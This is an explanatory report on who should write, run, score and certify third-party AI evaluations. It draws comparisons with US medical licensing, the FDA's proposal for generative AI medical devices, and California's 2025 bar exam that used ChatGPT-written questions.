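# Who writes the test and who certifies the model: dividing roles in third-party AI evaluation

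## The roles in testing and approving an AI model

In third-party AI evaluation, people outside the companies that build AI models examine the models and the companies themselves. Developers, governments and customers use these evaluations to learn what a model can do, where it fails and whether its safeguards hold. The work includes writing a test, deciding which models must take it, running it, setting the passing score, and certifying that a model has met the requirement. One organisation can do all of these jobs, or several can divide them. Long before AI, other fields faced the question of whether the organisation that writes a test should also decide what passes.

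The most common complaint about AI testing is that developers do every job themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with older industries, where Boeing would not be the only party to decide whether a plane with a structural fault was ready to fly, and a public company does not decide whether its own accounts deserve a clean audit. Bringing in an outsider answers only part of this complaint, because an outside body that writes a test and then certifies models against it may be independent of the developer but still decides whether its own test is good enough.

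### The roles, in order

The *test author* writes the tasks and scoring rules of an exam or benchmark. Anyone who relies on the test also needs its *validation*, which is evidence that the test measures what people use its scores to claim. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of companies that build frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), gives the example of a test for biological weapons risk, where questions about pathogens may measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Test authors often keep some items secret from developers, as a *holdout set*, so that models can't train on the answers.

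*Eligibility* is the rule for which candidates or models may or must take a test and, for models, in which version and configuration. This is simpler for people, such as candidates for a medical licence, than for models. A model sold under one name may come in several versions, with different instructions, tools and filters around it, and the developer may change any of these soon after the test.

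The *test runner* administers the test to a model and records the scores, and need not be the test's author. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. It covers only the use of existing tests, but it lists many decisions for the runner to make and record, including how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, and whether to switch off its safeguards.

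The *pass mark* is the score or finding at which a model counts as meeting the requirement. Many AI tests have none, and readers draw their own conclusions from the published scores. When a test measures a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, a model passes by scoring low.

*Certification* is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a defined model or system meets a stated requirement. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined, not to a whole family of models or a brand, and that an updated version needs a new review.

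Evaluators and certifiers also need *designation*, which is official recognition that they are competent and independent enough to do their work. In product testing, designation takes the form of accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body other than the evaluators should grant it, because an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff, methods or standing. Several US states have begun to legislate for designation.

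The last step is the *release decision*, whether to make a model available. The developer makes this decision, or a regulator does where the law requires it. A certificate may inform the decision without settling it.

### Benchmark, evaluation, audit, certificate

People in the field use "benchmark" and "evaluation" loosely. A benchmark is a set of tasks, usually public, with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. An evaluation, in the wider sense, is the whole exercise of testing a model to answer a question about it, and may use several benchmarks or none. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", but notes that others often call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation".

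An audit examines a company's practices, including its records, its decisions, and whether it did what it promised. Usage varies here too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies "audit" to checks on a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and reserves "assurance" for work that also covers the processes behind them. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms let a company tick boxes and appear rigorous while ignoring real risks.

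A certificate supports a yes-or-no decision, and a benchmark score is often the wrong evidence for one. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* explains why using a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed. A researcher could therefore still have relied on the old scores to pick the better of two models. But a regulator with a pass mark of 75 per cent would have approved a model that scored 80 on the old images, even though it would have failed on the new ones.

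Koyejo warns that the ranking of models can also break down when some developers train towards a test more than others do. But errors in development and certification affect different people. A developer who misreads a benchmark during development loses some time and computing power, whereas a mistaken certificate usually harms users who had no part in the measurement. Certificates this demanding exist for medical devices and aircraft. Koyejo thinks that researchers mostly do not yet know how to build one for AI systems that people put to open-ended use.

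Much of what outside evaluators now publish is expert opinion rather than a benchmark or a certificate. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed a report in which the developer Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. This is a sensible opinion, but whether it would count as a pass depends on whether the requirement was that the risk be low or that the developer show it to be low.

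### One model through the chain

In an invented example, a model cannot receive a certificate if it can break into more than 20 per cent of a set of mock company networks. The test has 100 networks. A model called Heron 2 is tested with its safeguards off, plenty of time to reason and five attempts at each network. It breaks into 26, so it fails.

The test author could have changed that. Suppose 20 of the networks run on cloud services, and Heron 2 broke into 12 of those. If the author moves those 20 to a different test, the tally becomes 14 out of 80, or 17.5 per cent, and Heron 2 passes. There may be good reasons to move them, but it matters whether the author settled the scope before anyone ran the model. A body that both writes the test and certifies the model can change the scope after seeing the result.

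A model could also pass because of which versions the rule covers. The developer plans to sell Heron 2 in two forms: a public chatbot with filters that refuse most hacking requests, and an unfiltered version for security firms. If the rule covers only the public chatbot, the count might drop to 9, and nobody would test the unfiltered version, which was the one that first worried people.

The runner might allow one attempt per network instead of five and record 15 successes. It could also reach the model through a cloud provider that serves a compressed, weaker copy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document the provider and the reasoning setting, and warns that the number of attempts affects results on tests that count the best of several. A runner on a tight budget has an honest reason to choose the cheaper setting each time,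 and on a test of dangerous abilities that choice usually favours the developer.

A crude way to let Heron 2 pass is to raise the pass mark from 20 to 30. A less visible way is to change how the rule treats uncertainty. Heron 2 scored 26, but with only 100 networks the margin of error is roughly nine points either way, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 17 and 35 per cent. A rule that fails a model only when this whole range lies above 20 would let Heron 2 through. The opposite rule, which passes a model only when the whole range lies below 20, would fail even a model that scored 14. Choosing between these rules is a judgement about who should bear the risk of error, not a measurement, and a test author has no special authority to make it.

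The certifier can pass a model without any new test. Suppose it certified Heron 1 last year and the developer describes Heron 2 as a minor update. The certifier can then extend the old certificate. If it refuses, the developer can take the same file to another certifier, and how lenient that certifier is depends on the body that designates certifiers. If that body has recognised a firm with no experience of computer security, it has in effect already lowered the standard for approval.

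Finally, if no law requires a certificate, the developer can publish the failing result, promise to monitor customers closely, and release Heron 2 anyway.

Most of these choices can reasonably be defended, and nobody in this example falsified a score. A body with a slight preference for one outcome could reach it just by resolving a few open questions in that outcome's favour.

### Where the preference comes from

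A *conflict of interest* is a financial or other stake that could bias an organisation's judgement about a test or a result. The most familiar example is income from the company it assesses. Under an *issuer pays* arrangement, that company chooses and pays its assessor, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that this gives evaluators a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. The pressure is worse for small organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many AI assessors are small. Developers acknowledge the problem. When Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to evaluate its models in-house, Anthropic said it would fund the work directly for now but that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

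Pride in its own test can bias a certifier even when it takes no money from the developer. Of all the conflicts, only this one comes directly from having the same organisation write the test and certify the model. A certifier that discovers a flaw in its own test has to admit that some of its earlier certificates may be worthless, so it has reason to look less hard for flaws and to explain them away when others find them. This bias can also harm the developer, because the certifier may defend a faulty task that wrongly fails a model.

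The wish to keep their access to models may also influence evaluators. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only with its developer's permission, and they might not be invited back after a harsh report. How much this matters depends on the organisation. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood Research wrote that Redwood does not depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Losing them would probably threaten an organisation whose main work is testing models before release.

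Equity held by staff is easier to deal with because a rule can forbid it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a wider rule, under which an evaluator also steps aside when an immediate family member owns shares.

No such rule works for shared professional circles. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that people who share networks and ideas about AI risk will also share blind spots. Evaluators can face doubts about these ties even when they take no money from developers. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff,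 The Straits Times reported. In a public letter quoted in the same article, more than 100 AI researchers ask that, at a minimum, developers neither own nor govern evaluators, the two have no other significant business together, and no payment depend on the findings. Those conditions would still allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, and they do not cover access, social ties or who writes the test.

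### Who holds the roles today

For frontier models, the developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides whether to release the model. Developers, nonprofits, universities and government institutes all write tests, but in the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers set the risk thresholds, decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Evaluators have gained some freedom to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions from METR but cannot veto its findings, while evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how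 they should report it. Certification and designation, the two roles that would turn a finding into a formal pass, remain largely unfilled.

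## How doctors are licensed, and the FDA's proposal to examine medical AI in a similar way

American medicine has long filled the roles that are vacant in AI testing. State medical boards license doctors under their own rules, but all rely on national examinations written by other organisations. Specialty boards write their own exams and issue their own certificates. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices may go on sale, raised the possibility of examining generative AI devices somewhat as the profession examines doctors.

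### From medical school to licence

Most American doctors hold an MD degree and take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Two nonprofits own it. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) develops tests, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the 70 state and territorial boards that use the results. Before the USMLE began in 1992, candidates could qualify through either of two exams. The USMLE programme says its founders wanted all MDs to meet one standard, wherever they had trained. The exam has three parts, called Steps. According to *The United States Medical Licensing Examination*, an older account of the programme, most students at accredited US schools take Step 1 at the end of their second year and Step 2 before they graduate. Most doctors take Step 3 during residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school.

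Committees of scientists, teachers and practising doctors from across the country write the questions. NBME editors and psychometricians (specialists in measuring ability) then review them, and revise or discard any that rest on outdated practice (USMLE, 2024). Working doctors and the NBME are therefore joint authors of the test, with the doctors providing medical knowledge and the NBME providing expertise in testing.

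Other bodies largely decide who can take the exams. A student at an American medical school qualifies if a recognised accreditor has approved the school. For graduates of foreign schools, the Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates (ECFMG) checks that the school meets its requirements and confirms the candidate's credentials. The programme itself bars candidates who have failed a Step four times from taking it again.

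A management committee sets the pass mark. Its members come from the NBME, the FSMB, the ECFMG and the public, and it reviews the mark for each Step about every three years. According to USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024), in its latest review of Step 1 the committee considered recommendations from panels of doctors and educators with no connection to the programme; surveys of state boards, hospital training directors, medical school staff and candidates; and data on score trends and precision. It voted to keep the mark unchanged.

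Formally, the exam programme only recommends a pass or a fail, and the state board decides whether to grant the licence. Boards also require supervised training after medical school and check an applicant's record, so a board can accept a candidate's passing score and still refuse the licence.

The separation is not complete. The NBME helps to write the exam and has members on the committee that sets the pass mark, and the FSMB co-owns the exam that its member boards rely on. NBME (2026) describes its work as subject to review by its board of directors, an advisory council and outside collaborators, but it chose that structure itself. The NBME is also the source of the research that the USMLE programme cites to validate the exam, which links better scores to better patient outcomes.

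These overlaps probably do less damage than they would in AI testing, because the NBME has little to gain from passing any particular candidate. Candidates pay for the exam, which resembles an issuer-pays arrangement, but an MD who finds the USMLE too hard can't switch to an easier exam, whereas a company choosing among several evaluators can pick an easier one. The NBME and the FSMB have more to gain from keeping the exam important, and that interest could influence the pass mark.

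### How a panel arrives at a pass mark

Panels like those that advised on Step 1 commonly use the Angoff method, named after the American testing expert William Angoff. The judges first agree on a description of a borderline candidate, one who knows just enough to practise safely. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across judges becomes the recommended pass mark.

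Suppose three judges rate a test of five questions, giving their estimates in per cent:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Expected score out of 5 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The pass mark is 3.2 out of five, or 64 per cent. On a 200-question exam with the same mix of questions, a candidate would need 128 correct answers. Without Judge B, the mark would rise to 67 per cent, or 134 answers, so whoever picks the judges has some control over who passes.

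Under this method, the test author can't make the exam easier to pass just by writing easier questions, as long as the judges notice that they are easier. If the author replaced question 5 with an easier one that the judges rated at 75 on average, the pass mark would rise to 3.6.

Judges are often too strict or too lenient when they work from imagination, so many panels show them how real candidates performed and let them revise their estimates. This keeps the pass mark realistic but also ties it to how well recent candidates did. The Sheriff of Sodium's *A peek inside the USMLE sausage factory* (2019), a blog post by a critic of the exam, argues that the Step 1 pass mark had become "a moving target". On this view, the programme kept raising the mark as students improved because an exam that almost everyone passes would seem pointless. The mark could also have risen because doctors need to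 know more than they once did. The decision to hold the mark in 2024 is weak evidence against the critic's view, since it is only one decision.

The Angoff method is difficult to apply to AI because of its first step. Judges can picture a borderline doctor because they have taught and supervised many, but nobody has comparable experience with borderline AI systems. Such a system might also answer question 5 correctly but fail question 1.

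### Specialty boards

A licence allows a doctor to practise medicine in general. Specialty boards, 24 of which belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties, certify doctors in particular specialties. Each board writes its exam, decides who may take it, sets the pass mark and issues the certificate. Certification is legally voluntary, but many hospitals and insurers expect it.

The main criticism of the boards concerns renewal. The largest, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), used to issue certificates for life, but doctors certified since 1990 must renew them. Critics object that the boards collect fees from a requirement they imposed, and that there is little evidence that renewal improves care. A group of internists sued ABIM, accusing it of using its control of first certificates to force doctors to buy the renewal programme. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal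 of the case in 2021.

The boards reply that medicine changes and knowledge fades, so patients can learn little from a certificate issued decades ago. They also argue that practising specialists are best able to write the questions, and they cite studies that associate certification with better care. But ABIM apologised in 2015 for parts of its programme, and it now lets doctors answer questions over several years instead of taking one long exam every ten years.

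Critics of the specialty boards complain that they test too much, whereas the usual worry about certifiers with a conflict of interest is that they will pass too many people. The incentive to over-test also comes from combining the roles, because a body that sells both the test and the certificate earns more when it demands more testing. A rival, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, offers cheaper renewal without an exam of its own, but requires an earlier certificate from an established board and continuing education. This gives doctors a choice, but also lets them look for the least demanding certifier.

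### What the FDA has proposed

The FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026. MedTech Dive reported that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them without generative AI. A typical older device does one narrow task, such as marking suspicious areas on a lung scan, and its maker can test it on a representative set of scans. A chatbot that advises patients accepts any question and may answer the same one differently each time. The FDA reasons that nobody can test every possible input, just as no medical school can test a student on every patient they will meet, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

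The FDA stresses on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. It takes no position on whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The FDA is therefore putting the proposals to the public as questions, although it may well build on them later.

The amount of testing would depend on risk, which the FDA measures by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consulting firm for device makers, gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot, even though the device only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to such advice would not lower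 the risk rating.

The device would then go through a "competency-based" assessment in two stages. The first is benchmarking, or testing the device on prepared cases away from patients. The FDA lists ten elements to choose from, covering safety, clinical skill, reliability across situations and patients, and the conduct of agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Some resemble a medical exam, such as calculating a dose from a patient's weight. In others, which have no equivalent in the USMLE, testers would reword a question or reorder the facts to see whether the answer changed, and would try to manipulate the device into giving advice outside its purpose. The FDA also counts needless alarm as a failure, so a device that sent every patient to the emergency department would do badly.

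The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks how the device performs in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five approaches, from the least to the most demanding:

- running the device on records of real patients' past cases;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside clinicians but nobody treating the patient sees its output;
- consultations with actors trained to play patients;
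- having clinicians judge its work on real cases;
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may assign them at random to care with or without the device.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards, for example by repeating the benchmarks or having independent clinicians review samples of its output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

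### Which roles the paper assigns

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking whether qualified independent third parties could support benchmarking, maintain the evaluation datasets, carry out parts of the assessment, or act as expert adjudicators, who judge whether an answer is good enough.

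| Role | Doctor's licence | Specialty certificate | Generative AI device in the FDA's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test author | NBME and committees of doctors and scientists | Specialty board | Open; the FDA suggests what to test |
| Eligibility | Accreditors and the ECFMG; the programme limits attempts | Specialty board | Existing device law, with tests chosen by intended use and risk |
| Test runner | The USMLE programme | Specialty board | Manufacturer responsible; third parties might run parts |
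| Adjudicator | The USMLE programme | Specialty board | Experts independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer |
| Pass mark | USMLE management committee | Specialty board | Fixed before testing; the standard of comparison is open |
| Formal approval | State medical board | Specialty board | FDA |
| Designation of outside evaluators | Each state chooses which exams to accept | Hospitals and insurers choose which certificates to accept | Open |

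Many medical devices use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built. The FDA wants evidence about the finished device rather than the model inside it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device's manufacturer would have to produce that evidence. This makes it clearer which version to test than in most AI evaluation, because the test would cover the same filters, instructions and tools that patients encounter.

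The paper's firmest position is that adjudicators should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the foundation model. The FDA would expect the same of an AI system acting as adjudicator. But an independent adjudicator can only judge answers to the questions in the test, so a manufacturer that writes the test can still leave out the cases where its device is weakest.

How to set the pass mark is less clear. The FDA expects manufacturers to fix their acceptance criteria before testing, which would stop them from changing the criteria after seeing the result. Lenz objects that the agency does not explain how to derive those criteria for a device whose answers vary, and argues that this question should come before the discussion of risk and test methods.

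Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that, under the FDA's proposal, a manufacturer might compare its device with either a panel of qualified clinicians who agree on an answer or a median clinician in practice. The two comparisons could give opposite results. If three clinicians each diagnose 80 per cent of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right about 90 per cent of the time. A device that is right 85 per cent of the time would be more accurate than each clinician but less accurate than the panel.

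Both standards are also stricter than the one for doctors. By definition, about half of clinicians perform below the median, but a licensing exam only tests whether a candidate knows enough to practise safely. There may be good reasons to demand more of a device that could advise millions of people, but whoever chooses the comparison sets the pass mark. Under the FDA's current approach, the manufacturer would probably propose the comparison and the agency would accept or reject it.

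If nobody else takes on the open roles, the manufacturer will fill most of them. It would write or select the benchmark, run it and propose the pass mark, and the FDA would review the submission. Independent adjudicators would partly address the complaint that companies grade themselves, but companies would still write or choose their own tests.

### Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra took the comparison with doctors further in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, proposing that AI be licensed much as doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants are. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarised their plan. An AI system would first pass "AI national board examinations" and then work under supervision in accredited hospitals, as a resident does. Its licence would define which functions it may perform,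 for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow. Every year the system would take an updated set of benchmarks, and a board could suspend its licence or require changes.

Bressman and colleagues would ideally have a new federal digital licensing board issue the licence. In an alternative version that uses existing bodies, the FDA would still assess AI before release, so that developers need not apply to 50 states. State medical boards would handle oversight and discipline, and a federal body would coordinate them. The plan divides the work after the exam in some detail, but its table of parallels between doctors and AI lists no counterpart to the NBME, so who would write the AI board exam remains unspecified.

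Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and Blumenthal of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health made a similar proposal in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they would have AI take traditional certification exams, practise under expert clinicians, and retrain and recertify over time. They leave open whether the FDA or a new public-private national review board should certify these systems. They also suggest funding the work through public-private partnerships. That could spread the cost, but it might mean that developers help fund the body that certifies their products.

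Traditional exams would be a poor test for AI, even though using them would settle who writes the test, since the NBME and the specialty boards already write them. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the USMLE in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights, but that didn't prove it could treat patients.

### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for specialists in medical regulation, counts more than 500 comments and describes their advice as varied. The clearest answer on who should write the exam comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the FDA should develop evaluation standards with industry and standards organisations rather than write them alone.

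The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it suggests that a device has broad, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising urgent cases, and record where the device is unreliable. The objection is sound, because a doctor's licence covers almost any patient on the strength of an exam, a degree and a residency, which together support a general judgement, while good results on ten benchmarks support only a narrower one.

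The argument about authorship is weaker. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, so its proposal would let companies help write the exam for their own products. The doctors who write the USMLE, by contrast, are not candidates for it. Industry does have knowledge that the test writers need, but manufacturers could contribute it by suggesting tasks and pointing out errors, without choosing or seeing the final questions.

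Before the paper appeared, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient. The American College of Radiology, whose members use many of these devices, wanted the agency to update its routes to approval. Even if its existing powers are sufficient, the FDA would still need a test, and the technology trade group CTA told the agency that no standardised protocols existed for proving that generative AI tools are clinically valid and accurate.

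### Where the comparison with doctors fails

Unlike a doctor, a medical AI device can change within days of passing an exam, even if its manufacturer does nothing. The company that supplies the foundation model may update the model, and the device may then give different advice. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes and who should approve them. The options range from the manufacturer noting the change in its own records to the FDA giving permission before the change takes effect. A manufacturer could also agree on a plan with the FDA in advance, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them.

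The annual exam that Bressman and colleagues propose would come too late for a model that changes every few weeks. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that may help by letting the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. But faster review doesn't settle who runs the repeat test. If a manufacturer tests each update itself, an independent first exam soon becomes poor evidence about the device on sale.

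AI developers can also train a model on the exam, sometimes without meaning to. Foundation models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include published test questions and their answers, as happened with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The FDA lists this contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks, along with scores that tend to bunch near the top and questions that tend not to represent real patients. Medical students also practise on old questions, but few can memorise thousands of them without learning some medicine, and the USMLE keeps its current questions secret.

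A device manufacturer often can't check for contamination, because it doesn't know what data the foundation model's developer used for training. The FDA suggests a voluntary file in which the developer would describe its training data confidentially, but Innolitics reports that the agency recognises developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A holdout set would give better protection, and the need to keep its questions secret from the manufacturer is a strong reason to involve a third party.

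Even secret questions become less useful with repeated testing, because each time a developer sees its score, it learns something about what kinds of answers score well. Models that are updated often would also be tested often, so the body that maintains the dataset would have to keep writing new questions, and somebody would have to pay for them.

Repeated attempts make a test easier to pass by luck, even when no question leaks. Suppose a device answers 75 per cent of cases correctly in the long run, and the pass mark is 80 on a test of 100 cases. It has about a 15 per cent chance of passing. If the manufacturer can take the test ten times, with fresh cases each time, and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 80 per cent. The USMLE limits attempts and records every failure. A similar rule for AI would require someone other than the manufacturer to run the test, or at least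 to count the attempts.

The most important difference is how much an examiner can infer from an exam result. An examiner who knows that a candidate understands kidney disease can reasonably assume they have many other abilities, such as noticing when a patient stops breathing and keeping the dose the same when a question is phrased differently. These abilities tend to occur together in people, and medical school and residency check many that the exam misses. An AI system can answer hard questions about kidney disease and still fail at something no examiner would think to ask a doctor. The NBME's finding that higher scores are associated with better patient outcomes is based on human doctors, so it can't validate the same questions for an AI system.

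Clinical confirmation should catch some of these failures, which is a good reason for the FDA to add it to benchmarking. Shadow deployment, one of the cheaper forms, can't show whether clinicians would trust the device too much, because they never see its advice. A prospective study could show this, but only for the version of the device it tested.

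## The California bar exam of February 2025

American lawyers, like doctors, get their licence from a state authority that relies on an exam mostly written by others. In California, the state Supreme Court admits lawyers and sets the pass mark. The State Bar, a public corporation that regulates the profession, runs the exam twice a year. Its Committee of Bar Examiners decides the format and content, subject to the court's approval. Half the score comes from written answers and half from 200 multiple-choice questions. For years the State Bar bought those questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit that develops them for many states.

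In February 2025 the State Bar used its own questions instead. A contractor it paid to assess the exam's quality had written 29 of them with ChatGPT.

### How the contractor came to write questions

The State Bar was running out of money in its admissions fund and hoped to save on exam halls by letting candidates take the exam at home. The NCBE doesn't allow remote exams with its questions, so in August 2024 the State Bar hired Kaplan, a test preparation company, to write new ones for the exam six months later. The NCBE may take up to three years to develop a question, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

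The State Bar also planned to reuse questions from the question bank for its first-year law students' exam. In October, staff noticed that these left out topics the bar exam had to cover, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on police searches. They assumed Kaplan was too busy to write the missing questions, so they asked ACS Ventures, the firm of psychometricians that already analysed the State Bar's exams. ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics, ran them through ChatGPT and tidied the structure of the results. It did not check whether the questions were legally accurate, according to the State Bar's April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*.

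Panels of lawyers and law teachers did that check, but ACS designed their procedure, trained the panellists, led their meetings and reported their verdicts. After the exam, ACS analysed how each question performed, chose which ones to drop from scoring and recommended a pass mark.

The petition gives the number of scored questions from each source. The number that ACS flagged for poor performance comes from a table in the California State Auditor's audit, *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026).

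| Source | On the exam | Flagged | Dropped | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 | 100 |
| First-year exam bank | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 | 48 |
| ACS, using ChatGPT | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 200 | 40 (20%) | 29 | 171 |

### How the authorship became public

When the State Bar asked the Supreme Court in October 2024 to approve the new exam, it described Kaplan's contract, including the use of first-year questions, and mentioned no other author. The court agreed on 22 October. Eight days later, staff asked ACS to write questions for the exam. The California State Auditor found that staff did not tell the State Bar's executive director, its board or the Committee of Bar Examiners.

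After the exam, candidates complained at public meetings about typos and strange wording that made them suspect AI, the Daily Journal reported. The State Bar confirmed their suspicion on 21 April 2025, near the end of a press release about adjusting scores. According to the Daily Journal, the State Bar said that some questions came from ACS, "the State Bar's independent psychometrician", and that ACS had used AI. At the Lectern's *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court* (2025) called this a "by-the-way disclosure".

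The justices had not known either. Three days after the release, they told the State Bar to explain how and why it had used AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025). The State Bar answered in its petition of 29 April, where it named ChatGPT and gave statistics for all 29 questions.

### Did ACS approve its own work?

Some law teachers objected mainly to who wrote the questions. One told the ABA Journal that it was "irresponsible and reckless" to use questions written by psychometricians who were not lawyers. A commentary in the Daily Journal instead called it "a blatant conflict of interest" for a supposedly independent psychometrician to write 13 per cent of the scored questions and later validate them.

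The State Bar of California replied that it was confident the questions were valid, Fortune reported. In its petition, the State Bar added that the panels had reviewed every question without knowing who wrote it, that a legal expert had also reviewed the questions, and that the scored questions had a reliability of 0.89, above the desirable minimum of 0.80.

The blind panels are a fair answer to part of the charge because, although ACS ran the meetings, the panellists judged the questions and State Bar staff chose the panellists. The reliability figure is a weaker answer because it measures only how consistently the questions rank candidates, and a highly consistent exam can still contain legal errors or test the wrong skills. ACS also calculated the figure after dropping 29 questions; with all 200, it was 0.87.

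ACS had the most freedom to favour its own questions after the exam, when it decided which to drop. It started with 17 questions that had "negative discrimination", meaning that weaker candidates were more likely than stronger ones to get them right. In one of ACS's criminal law questions, half the candidates chose B and only a third chose A, the official answer. Those who chose A tended to do worse on the exam overall. Such a question probably has the wrong official answer or misleads people who know the law. ACS had written six of the 17 and dropped them all.

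ACS then used its judgement to remove eight more questions, to get down to 175 scored questions, as on the NCBE's exam. Four were Kaplan's, four came from the first-year bank and none were its own. This is weak evidence that ACS favoured its own questions, because it had written only 23 of the 183 questions left before this cut, and a random draw of eight would have included about one of them. Four more Kaplan questions, which the legal expert had doubts about, were removed last. ACS had written seven of the 19 flagged questions that still counted towards scores.

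An impartial analyst could easily have made the same choices, and ACS also produced the figures that made its own questions look worst. The California State Auditor concluded that ACS's several roles created the appearance of influence over the questions, their evaluation and the scoring, but did not accuse it of bias. The State Bar acknowledged to the auditor that these combined roles had increased the risk of perceived conflicts of interest.

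### The harm from failed delivery

Most of the harm to candidates came from a different contractor, Meazure Learning, which ran the exam online and at test centres, so a better check on the questions would not have prevented it. More than half of the candidates who answered a survey reported crashes, and over two-thirds said copying and pasting did not work. Echelman (2026), in *Audit*, reported that at one point candidates could see other people's answers. The State Bar lost at least $4 million in refunds and fee waivers. Candidates later sued Meazure and agreed to settle for $1.35 million, according to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*.

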